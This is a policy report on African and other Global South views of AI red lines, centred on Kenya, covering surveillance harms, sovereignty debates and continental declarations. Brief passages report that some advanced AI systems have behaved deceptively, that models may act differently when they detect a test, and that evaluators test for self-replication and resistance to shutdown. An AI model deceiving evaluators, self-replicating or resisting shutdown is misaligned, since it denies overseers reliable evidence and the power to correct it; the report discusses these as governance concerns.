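# African and Other Global South Perspectives on AI Governance and Red Lines, with a Focus on Kenya

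## What AI red lines are and which countries are meant by the Global South

An AI red line is a prohibition on some use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that holds in all circumstances. For example, a law that forbids police from using facial recognition at all draws a red line, while a law that allows it with a judge's warrant only regulates it. Researchers, campaigners and some governments have proposed red lines for autonomous weapons, AI help with biological weapons, mass surveillance and systems that could escape human control. In September 2025, a large group of scientists and former political leaders asked governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026.

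Companies in the United States and China build most of the AI models that red lines would cover, but most of the people those models will affect live in other countries. African governments, researchers and citizens do not always have the same fears as the people who draft red-line proposals. Kenya is the main African case in this report. It belongs to the international network of government bodies that test advanced AI, and it has an AI bill in draft.

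### Banning a use and banning a behaviour

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal, define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, reviewed the laws, bills and guidelines of twenty jurisdictions, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, that host no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). They found 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI, but only 39 are absolute, as the organisers' definition requires. Even in the European Union, whose AI Act the organisers cite as a precedent, about nine in ten prohibitions have conditions.

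Mass surveillance is the standard example of a forbidden use of AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a fairly precise version of the rule, which came out of a closed meeting of experts in London in December 2025. Under this version, nobody may use AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression, or turn existing public cameras to that purpose. The rule binds whoever operates the system, such as a police force, an interior ministry or a contractor. The firm that trained the face-matching software is not in breach. Because the rule forbids a purpose, operators may lawfully use the same cameras and software to look for a missing child.

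An inspector therefore learns little by examining the software. Finding out how the operator used it requires search logs, procurement contracts, court disclosure or testimony from people the police picked up, and by then the harm has happened. The operator is often the state, which would have to investigate itself. Existing law gives little help. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 56 percent do not indicate who would notice a breach. Where a text addresses detection, it leaves the regulated party to monitor itself more than half the time and names someone else in only 14 percent of cases. Absolute bans are less likely than conditional ones to specify a means of detection, and 27 of the 39 specify none.

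Self-replication is an example of a forbidden behaviour. The Call's organisers suggest a ban on developing or deploying AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This would bind the developer and forbid the ability itself, whatever its intended use, so a company could be in breach before it had any customers. Evaluators would detect the ability through a safety evaluation, a structured test of whether a model can or will do something dangerous. They might place the model in a sealed computing environment, give it access to its own files and some rented processing power, and record whether it gets a working copy running on a second machine.

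*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that self-replication suits a red line better than most behaviours because it consists of identifiable actions with identifiable results. "Power-seeking" is not identifiable in this way, since a model that acquires extra computing capacity may be gathering influence or just finishing its user's task. For such cases, the essay recommends defining one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable one, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Once the line is clear enough, the developer has to prove that its system will not cross it.

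Developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that, according to the essay, because nobody can trace in detail why such a model produces a given output and because users keep finding prompts that defeat its safeguards. The experts in London added that some models behave differently when they detect a test. So although a ban on a behaviour can apply earlier than a ban on a use, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks. The same is true of the other common example, help with weapons of mass destruction, where evaluators check whether a model gives a novice usable instructions when it should refuse.

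The two types differ more in how a rule is worded than in what it is about. The OECD essay lists public surveillance both as a use that operators must avoid and as a behaviour that developers must make impossible. Under the second rule, a household AI agent would refuse to track the neighbours even if its owner ordered it to. National lawmakers have mostly prohibited uses. Schwab and colleagues counted 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes (specified harmful results, however they come about). The international debate focuses more on capabilities.

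The two kinds of rule address two kinds of danger. Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as helping to make a pathogen. Deployment risk comes from how an institution uses a system, whom it uses it on, and what redress those people have. A model that always follows instructions and has no dangerous knowledge still carries deployment risk if a government uses it to identify protesters.

### The Global Call of September 2025

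Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call, which had more than 200 prominent supporters, at the UN General Assembly, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. By mid-2026, over 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations, some of them African, had signed it. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign.

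The signatories warn of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, threats to security, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. They add that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, and that meaningful human control will become harder to exert. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The text contains no list of prohibitions. The signatories propose to hold only "advanced AI providers" to shared thresholds, which would leave out a police force that buys a surveillance system, even though they warn of human rights violations.

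The appeal asks for a working agreement by the deadline, but in their notes on next steps the organisers would accept either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers that opens talks on a treaty. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

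Under the organisers' plan, any treaty would have three main parts: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, appointed by the parties, to oversee implementation. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations. The organisers envisage technical checks by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

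They also offer ten examples of possible red lines, without endorsing any. They report that six risk domains came up independently at all six of their workshops, none of which took place in Africa. The domains are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. The table matches the examples to the domains by subject.

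| Example of a red line | Type | Matching domain |
|---|---|---|
| Handing nuclear launch decisions to AI | Use | None by name |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | None |
| AI that passes itself off as human | Use | None by name |
| Child abuse material and manipulation of minors | Use | Children's safety |
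| Superhuman persuasion of large populations | Use | Mass manipulation |
| Uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents | Behaviour | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | CBRN weapons |
| Self-replication without authorisation | Behaviour | Loss of control |
| Systems that humans cannot shut down | Behaviour | Loss of control |

Every behaviour on the list has a corresponding domain, but three of the six uses (nuclear launch, impersonation and mass surveillance) do not. Nuclear launch could perhaps go under autonomous weapons and impersonation under manipulation, but mass surveillance doesn't fit any of the domains.

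Surveillance was omitted even though workshop participants had raised it. At the London meeting, one of the six workshops, 76 experts from 16 countries identified seven domains. The seventh was human rights and justice, and political surveillance was the first risk listed under it. The organisers' list includes only what recurred at every workshop, and surveillance evidently did not. Schwab and colleagues found that nine of the twelve surveillance provisions in their collection fit none of the six domains. Eight of those nine come from the EU's AI Act, which makes them the largest body of binding AI prohibition law in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that the campaign includes surveillance among its examples, but a negotiator who started from the domains would not find it there.

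Other lists have the same gap. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, gives four areas of concern: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation that undermines democracy, and loss of control. But people with concerns other than catastrophe also speak of red lines. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, did so in September 2026 and called for common limits with independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

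### The precedents, and what UNESCO's members agreed

To show that such agreements are possible, the Call's organisers point to the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation (1970), biological weapons (1975) and chemical weapons (1997), and to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-depleting chemicals. The chemical weapons treaty is closest to their design because it has a verification body, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The 1997 ban on landmines and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons are more relevant to countries without a sizeable AI industry, because coalitions of smaller states and campaigners secured them while the largest military powers stayed out. These two treaties show that smaller states can make binding law, but not that it will bind those who own the weapons or, in this case, the AI models.

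The AI-specific precedents the organisers cite include the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans must control nuclear weapons, and voluntary company pledges made in Seoul that year. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has the widest membership of these precedents. All 193 member states, including those in Africa, adopted it in November 2021, and it states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".

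The organisers call this a prohibition, but that overstates it, because the text says "should" and the member states agreed to apply it voluntarily. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of those states were known to carry out such surveillance. The Recommendation is therefore good evidence that governments will accept the norm in words, but not that they will accept inspection. In the preamble, the member states also noted that low- and middle-income countries had been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics.

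### The Global South and the global majority

"Global South" here means the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia. The term took on its current sense at the end of the Cold War, when it came to mean economically disadvantaged states, in contrast to the stable, wealthy states of the "North". *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) describes a second, looser usage that covers excluded people anywhere, including poor communities in rich countries. Some writers prefer to call the countries of the Global South the "global majority", because most of humanity lives in them and the phrase does not define them by what they lack.

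Both terms group together countries in very different positions. China is the clearest example. Its companies compete with American ones at the frontier of AI, and its investment and influence over technical standards shape what other countries can buy. Png notes that observers have called China's digital infrastructure programme abroad everything from neocolonialism to a real alternative to Western domination. India has no frontier developer, but it has an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks) and hosted the world AI summit in February 2026. "Global majority" has the same problem, because much of that majority lives in China and India, the two countries that fit the description least well. Together they have nearly twice the population of Africa.

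Science academies met under India's 2026 presidency of the BRICS group to discuss Global South cooperation, though the participants included Russia and Belarus. The academies' priorities for AI varied. According to Asianet Newsable's *BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026 on AI for sustainable development*, China's academy asked for shared benchmarks and evaluation methods, and Ethiopia's asked for cooperation on cybersecurity. Nigeria's emphasized uses of AI in science and government, while South Africa's supported open-source models and worried about cost. They agreed on some things, including shared computing infrastructure and multilingual models.

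Schwab and colleagues instead use the category "AI middle powers" for jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models but have some influence over how others deploy and regulate them. This excludes China and groups Kenya with Germany and Japan. The grouping accurately reflects who can regulate a model at its source, but it is rather misleading in other respects. On their composite score of economic, diplomatic and technical weight, Kenya ranks last of the twenty jurisdictions at 3.42, and France ranks first at 8.15.

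African states also differ among themselves. Nairobi, Lagos, Cape Town and Addis Ababa have technology industries, while many poorer countries are still extending electricity and internet access. Draft bills in Kenya and Nigeria would place some of the most demanding duties in the sample on AI providers, while South Africa has no provisions on evaluating general-purpose models. No African state took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention, and Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. A government and its citizens may also want different red lines, especially on surveillance, which the government itself may be conducting.

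### The international bodies

The African Union is the continent's political organisation, with 55 member states. In 2024 it adopted a Continental AI Strategy as non-binding guidance for its members. At the United Nations, African states coordinate their positions and votes through a separate grouping, the African Group.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 experts who serve as individuals. They assess evidence on what AI does and might do, but make no rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a forum for all member states and first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Call's organisers had hoped the Scientific Panel would set out which red lines are technically verifiable and the Global Dialogue would then define a set of red lines.

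The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. It links AI safety institutes and similar government bodies, which compare methods for testing advanced models. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members completed their first joint guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported that Kenya was the only African member at the launch. Kenya was still the only one in July 2026.

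## What African and other Global South governments ask of AI governance

African governments mostly ask for the means to build and use AI: computing power, data they control, trained people, money, and software that works in African languages. They also want to help write the international rules. They say much less about which AI uses or capabilities should be banned for everyone, and their main joint statements since 2024 contain investment goals and principles of responsible use but no red lines.

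### Development first, safety unevenly

The most systematic evidence on these priorities comes from *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, July 2026). They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union's strategy.

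The researchers considered automated text analysis but judged the collection too small and too mixed, so they read each document in full and graded it by hand. They graded each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and ethics, and how specific it is about implementation, monitoring and enforcement. Tone could be enthusiastic, cautious, or "instrumental", meaning that the document presents AI as a useful tool that needs management. For the speeches and statements, they also sorted governments into three postures. "Development champions" talk about growth and say little about risk, "governance advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" do a good deal of both.

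| Issuer | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Posture in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
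| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | Not graded | Not graded |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | Not graded | Not graded |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | Not graded | Not graded |
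| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | Not graded | Not graded |
| Uganda | Not graded | Not graded | Low | Development champion |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |

Every strategy scored high on development, including those of the two cautious countries. Every government's speeches also scored high, except Morocco's, which scored medium. Nigeria connects AI to its aim of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. But only two of the thirteen national strategies scored high on safety, and six scored low.

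Governments also tend to discuss safety less in speeches than in their strategies. Of the nine countries with grades for both, four scored lower in their speeches and only South Africa scored higher. The gap is widest for Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". One likely reason is that a strategy is expected to include a chapter on risk, while a speech to investors doesn't have to mention it.

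Iluobe and Selvan also divide safety into two kinds. Proximate safety covers harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, election manipulation, surveillance, biased decisions and cybercrime, which national regulators can in principle deal with. Structural safety covers slower and more diffuse dangers: a few states or companies gaining too much power through AI, the weakening of democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. No country can manage these alone. This division does not match the one between model risk and deployment risk, since a company's market dominance is a structural danger but not a capability of any model.

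When African governments discuss AI safety at all, they nearly always mean proximate harms. Iluobe and Selvan point out that these harms have identifiable victims, often including politicians themselves, and fit existing laws. They found hardly any sustained discussion of structural dangers and concluded that current policies seem to ignore these dangers.

That conclusion is sound for the loss of human control over AI, but too strong for the concentration of power. The researchers classify dependence on foreign technology as a structural concern, and they report that Kenya's national strategy treats "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as governance problems. African governments often discuss this dependence, but they call it a question of sovereignty and put it in the chapters on the economy, where a reader grading safety could easily miss it.

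The grades for single countries are weaker evidence than the overall pattern. The 35 documents come from eleven issuers, an average of about three each, so one speech could change a grade. The collection includes only occasions when AI was the main subject, and language barriers kept some material out. Iluobe and Selvan publish no list of the documents and report no second coder, so it is hard to know whether another reader would also have given Kenya "medium-high". The grade for institutional detail hardly separates the countries, because every strategy except Mauritania's received "substantive". Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample represents the most engaged governments, and attention to safety across the continent is probably lower than in the sample.

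### What the three continental texts ask for

African governments have set out their common demands in three main texts. Ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), a plan for 2025 to 2030, in Accra in July 2024. In April 2025, ministers and officials from 52 states signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, together with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and companies that promotes digital development. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania are not listed as signatories. The newest text is *The Africa Forward 2026 Summit Declaration* (2026), from the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi in May 2026. France co-hosted that summit and is a party to the declaration, so the declaration is less purely an African position than the other two texts.

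**Compute.** Africa had only 1.8 percent of the world's larger data centres in 2023, according to the African Union, and the continent's facilities met about a tenth of local demand. The Kigali signatories promised "sovereign compute infrastructure" in every region, with affordable access for universities and start-ups. In Nairobi, the leaders committed to raising investment across what they called the full AI stack, from broadband and clean energy to data centres and cloud services. Electricity may be a harder problem than chips. TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* reports that a billion-dollar data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned for Kenya is on hold, partly because it would need more power than the country can currently set aside for one site.

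**Data.** The African Union complains that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans, while African developers cannot access much of the data their own governments and firms have collected. Its strategy therefore combines personal data protection with regional data pools for public purposes, such as climate forecasting. In Nairobi, leaders' demands were more openly about ownership. *The Tech Ambitions Inside the Africa Forward Summit Declaration* (Ngugi 2026) explains that companies outside Africa build and profit from most of the models trained on African languages and content. The leaders also promised to protect African music, art and other creative work from use without compensation, though Ngugi notes that they did not explain how.

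**Languages and skills.** Developers lack the recorded speech and text they need to build good tools for many African languages. The African Union wants governments to invest in such tools, partly because it sees English-language generative AI as a threat to African cultures. The Nairobi leaders backed African language models and open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. The Kigali text has a good deal on skills, including stronger doctoral programmes and an African scientific panel on AI, but nothing specific on languages. The African Union would start with basic coding in primary schools and also train diplomats and members of parliament.

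**Finance.** The three texts differ on how to fund these expensive plans. The African Union wants AI development to depend mainly on African governments and investors, so that the resulting capabilities are sovereign, but it also seeks foreign partners. The Kigali signatories announced a $60 billion fund from public, private and philanthropic sources without stating who would contribute what. CIO Africa's *Africa’s AI Declaration Is A Good Start* called the Kigali declaration bold but "very, very fluffy in parts". The later Nairobi text included joint investment with French institutions. TechCabal describes the result as a hybrid strategy, in which governments take foreign capital and try to keep control of the data and infrastructure it pays for.

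The African Union also wants Africans to take a greater part in international talks on AI, and its strategy lists practical reasons why they are missing. Most meetings take place in rich countries, travel is expensive, Africans often don't hear about events, and some discussions are too technical for the people who could attend. The strategy proposes that the African Union Commission coordinate the continent's participation and hold workshops before major meetings to agree on common positions. It includes "future planetary and existential risks of AI" among the topics for the Commission to discuss in these talks.

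### Whether any of them contains a prohibition

Neither the African Union's strategy nor the Kigali declaration prohibits any use or behaviour of AI, though the Kigali signatories agreed that safeguards must prevent harm and protect privacy. The point-by-point summary of the Nairobi declaration in The Youth Cafe's *Africa Forward 2026 Summit Declaration* lists no ban under AI either. The passages quoted in People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration* commit the leaders to "responsible, safe, secure, trustworthy, and rights-respecting AI", with particular attention to children and vulnerable groups. A government could support all of these commitments without banning any particular system.

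The nearest thing to a red line is the African Union strategy's proposal for an independent regional ethics board. Research groups would apply to the board for review if they wanted to develop new, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. This resembles the licensing that supporters of red lines want for advanced models. But the strategy does not specify what would happen to a project that the board turned down, and groups in California or Hangzhou would have little reason to apply. The strategy also cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights body, called on states to maintain human control over AI. The African Union does not derive any prohibitions from this principle, though lawyers could.

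The strategy warns against "unlawful" and "illegal" surveillance, which leaves each government free to legalize its own surveillance. It also recommends AI for policing and crime prevention. It presents UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation as a framework for African states to follow, but omits the sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance, which those states had accepted three years earlier.

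When African governments chose their own priorities in these three texts, they did not include prohibitions. This does not mean that they oppose red lines. The first two texts predate the Global Call, and all three are mainly development plans, in which an investment target is more natural than a ban. A campaigner who wants African votes for a treaty will probably have to connect it to compute, data or money.

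### Sovereignty and the argument from colonial history

Most of these demands are about sovereignty, meaning African control over the data, machines and rules on which AI in Africa depends. In Nairobi, the leaders spoke of a "third path" that relies on neither American nor Chinese technology. In Algiers, African ministers made similar points about older infrastructure. MEA Tech Watch's *African ministers adopt Algiers Declaration on digital sovereignty* connects that declaration to growing concern over foreign ownership of undersea cables and cloud services. The South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, warns that African states could end up without digital industries of their own and dependent on foreign platforms and models.

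The case for sovereignty is partly about economics and security. A country that rents all its computing abroad pays in foreign currency and can lose access when a supplier or foreign government changes its policy. But many African scholars make the stronger claim that current AI governance continues colonial rule by other means. Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025) make this argument most fully in *TWAILing AI Governance*. They belong to Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school of legal thought whose members hold that international law has never been neutral and tends to preserve the advantages of the states that wrote it.

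Mudeyi and Effoduh see a parallel between colonial governments, which suppressed local learning and imposed their own, and AI models that work best in English and misrepresent other cultures. They see a similar parallel in regulation. African states had little say in the OECD's AI principles or the EU's AI Act but must adapt to both, much as colonies received legal codes drafted in Europe. They argue that even the ethical debate about AI reflects the worries of rich countries, and so gives less room to data sovereignty and the conditions of workers who label data and moderate content.

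The economic part of the argument is that foreign companies extract data from African users and sell them the resulting products, much as colonies exported raw materials and bought back finished goods. Mudeyi and Effoduh cite Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave people free access to a limited part of the internet and, they argue, served mainly to collect their data. They add that bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, discourage governments from passing data laws that would reduce those investors' profits. In *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present*, Junck (2026) also sees a colonial pattern in the physical network, since some undersea cables follow routes once used in the slave trade.

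The claim about exclusion is the strongest, because anyone can check who took part in negotiations. No African state negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention, for example. The claim about treaties is weaker. Mudeyi and Effoduh report that Nigeria requires companies to store certain data within the country and that the West African regional bloc promotes data protection rules, so governments evidently have some freedom to legislate. They also concede that African governments could have answered Free Basics with stronger laws. The comparison with colonial legal codes goes too far in one respect, because no African parliament is obliged to copy the AI Act, although companies and lawmakers have practical reasons to follow it.

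The argument also does not settle what the rules should be. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would protect people in Kisumu as well as in Paris, whoever drafted it. An unfair process is a reason to reopen the list of prohibitions and ask what the drafters missed, but it does not make the existing items wrong. Iluobe and Selvan reach a similar position while urging African governments to take advanced AI more seriously, partly because rules made elsewhere may otherwise govern African systems without reflecting African priorities, a condition they call governance dependency.

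### When sovereignty protects a government from scrutiny

Critics of the sovereignty agenda point out that control by an African state is not the same as control by its citizens. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argue that the state is best placed to protect people from AI harm but also inflicts it. Their main example is Kenya in June 2024, when young people protested against new taxes. Networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags with duplicate text and AI-generated pictures. Some of the pictures showed demonstrators with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. Tombe and Kilungu attribute this activity to the state and say the government also directed an internet shutdown. Their second example is AI propaganda by the Ethiopian state.

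None of this depended on foreign control of Kenyan data, and local control could have made it worse. A law requiring companies to store data inside the country keeps it from some foreign agencies but gives the national police easier access. That may be worthwhile if the courts and the data protection authority are independent, but where they are weak, a dissident might be safer with data stored on a server in Dublin. According to Junck, 30 of the 40 African countries in a 2024 index of responsible AI lacked robust safeguards, and she warns that vague rules leave loopholes for surveillance in the name of security.

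Sovereignty can also fail to keep out foreign influence. RightsCon, a large annual conference on digital rights, was due to meet in Zambia in May 2026, but Junck writes that it was cancelled after reported Chinese pressure on the Zambian government. If the reports are right, China and the Zambian government together closed a forum where Africans could have criticised both.

Defenders of sovereignty reasonably reply that weak institutions are a reason to strengthen African courts and regulators, not to leave the data with companies that are not accountable to African voters. Mudeyi and Effoduh also warn that biometric tracking and predictive analytics can reinforce oppressive state power. The disagreement matters most for red lines that bind the state, such as a ban on mass surveillance, because a government can refuse a foreign inspector in the name of sovereignty. It cannot use that argument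 against its own courts, an elected parliament or the African Commission, so prohibitions enforced by African bodies would be harder to dismiss as foreign interference.

### Brazil, India and China compared

Other large countries of the Global South also talk about development and sovereignty, but they differ on whether to prioritize limits on AI, access to it, or a role in deciding how it is governed.

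Brazil has gone furthest towards setting limits on AI. In December 2024 its Senate passed a general AI bill (No. 2338 of 2023) that would ban autonomous weapons and social scoring by public authorities, and would allow live facial recognition in public places only in listed cases. Brazil also wants a say in international AI governance. When it hosted the BRICS leaders in July 2025, they issued a joint statement that called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance.

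India has concentrated on access. In its AI guidelines of November 2025, the government decided that the country did not need a separate AI law for now, and it subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers. India has sought influence by hosting the 2026 summit and setting an agenda that emphasised spreading the benefits of AI more than prohibitions.

China already has access to AI, so it wants a leading role in governing it and offers access to other countries. It sponsored a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024, and a year later it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. China regulates AI services strictly at home. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports human control of AI but also insists on respect for national sovereignty, which appeals to governments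 wary of outside inspection.

African governments are closest to India in their emphasis on access, and like China, they appeal to sovereignty. But they have neither India's domestic market nor China's companies, so they have less to bargain with. For an African legislator who wants prohibitions, Brazil is the most useful example of the three, because its senators wrote bans into a bill while still aiming to build a domestic AI industry.

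### What African publics think

Ministers' speeches are poor evidence of what citizens want, and surveys of African opinion on AI are still limited. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, included Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Only 12 percent of Kenyan adults had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half in the United States, Germany, France and Japan. Claims that Kenyans support or oppose a particular rule therefore call for caution, because many would be hearing of the subject for the first time when surveyed.

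People who use the internet are more favourable to AI. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. In emerging economies, 57 percent were willing to trust AI, against 39 percent in advanced ones. Still, 70 percent of all respondents thought regulation was necessary. But the respondents came from online panels, and only 40 percent of Africans used the internet in 2023, according to the African Union. The farmers, informal traders and rural pensioners these panels miss often have the least power to contest a decision made by a machine.

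## Documented harms in surveillance, elections, credit and data work

Most of the AI harms that African researchers describe come from deploying fairly ordinary systems: police cameras, social media feeds, loan scores and identity registers. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, accepts that frontier models may be dangerous but argues that ordinary systems already threaten people's livelihoods, especially where public institutions have few resources to prevent or repair the damage. She sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

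Some of these harms are documented in a judge's findings or police admissions, but the only evidence for others is an undecided lawsuit or activists' fears about what the police might do with a camera. Writers sometimes repeat these allegations and fears as established fact. A ban would have prevented fewer of these harms than campaigners might expect, because several of the practices were already illegal.

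### Facial recognition and police cameras

Uganda is the clearest case because the police confirmed that they had used the country's surveillance cameras. The government paid the Chinese company Huawei at least $126 million for a national camera network with facial recognition and number-plate readers, which 522 operators ran from 83 monitoring centres. In November 2020, police arrested two opposition presidential candidates, and more than 50 people died in two days of protests. Police officials then said the cameras had helped them find some of the more than 836 people they arrested, according to Yahoo's *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020).

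The cameras were credited with only some of the arrests, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) states that they helped the police track down and arrest all of the more than 836 suspects. The police figure doesn't show how many people the software identified, how many matches were wrong, or how many of the suspects had only marched. A separate allegation that Huawei staff helped the government read the opposition politician Bobi Wine's messages concerns phone hacking, not the cameras.

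CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, points out that no court oversaw Uganda's facial recognition system, so the police could search for a face without asking anyone outside the government. The contract with Huawei was also classified.

The evidence from Zimbabwe is weaker. Segun and colleagues report that activists fear the government could misuse facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo. Wairagala Wakabi, director of the digital rights organisation CIPESA, goes further in CIVICUS's *AI*, an April 2026 interview. He says authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use such systems to identify and monitor critics, even after protests have ended. He may well be right, but the Zimbabwean police have made no admission like the one in Uganda, and published summaries of his research describe misuse in Zimbabwe as a fear.

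Wakabi and Tony Roberts edited that research, the latest count of African systems, for the African Digital Rights Network and Britain's Institute of Development Studies. According to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and vehicle tracking in public places. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million.

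The true total is certainly higher. The researchers had no figures for two of the eleven countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine, and they did not study the rest of the continent. *Safety and regulating risks*, an earlier publication from the Institute of Development Studies, put Ghana, Morocco and Zambia at over $250 million each. Kenya ranks third in the new study with a smaller sum, even though Zambia is also included, so each country's figure evidently depends on what the researchers could find and chose to include.

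ADF Magazine reports that a typical surveillance package has 2,000 to 5,000 cameras linked to a command centre, where software compares faces with identity registers, driving licences and telephone records. Chinese banks often finance these packages with soft loans that the borrower must spend on equipment from companies such as Huawei, Hikvision and ZTE, according to the law firm CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026).

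These sums measure the scale of surveillance, not any harm it caused. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the cameras reduce crime or terrorism, and court records show few prosecutions based on the footage. None of the eleven governments assessed the risks to human rights before installing its system. In Mozambique, the authorities reportedly placed cameras in areas where the opposition is strong, which suggests a political purpose but doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

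Kenya's police network has almost 2,000 cameras with facial recognition capacity, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*. CMS reports that the authorities used surveillance to monitor activists during the protests of 2024 and 2025, and that several of them were later abducted. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights has recorded 82 detentions since June 2024, according to Tombe and Kilungu, who add that at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025. The cameras' role in the abductions is much less clear, since the abductors could also have used phone location data or informers.

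The eleven-country study mainly recommends conditional rules. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* reports that the study recommends laws that define permitted uses, limit how long suppliers keep data and require a judge's approval for certain kinds of monitoring, along with independent oversight and an easy way for people to seek redress. Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University, whom CMS quotes, warns that such laws can themselves be dangerous, because governments often use legislation to legitimize surveillance.

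Uganda illustrates Jili's point. A warrant rule restrains the police only if judges are free to refuse, and a compliant court would have given the 2020 arrests a better legal basis. A complete ban on police facial recognition in public places would depend less on the courts. It would also be somewhat easier to check than a rule about what police may use the technology for, because auditors and journalists can look for a loan or a supplier's contract. But many contracts are secret, and a supplier can add face-matching software to ordinary cameras later.

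The larger difficulty is that the Ugandan government would have had to impose the ban on itself. The ban would probably have prevented the harm only if it had bound the supplier or the lender. Wakabi asks exporting states and donors to control these sales more strictly. Such controls would depend mostly on China.

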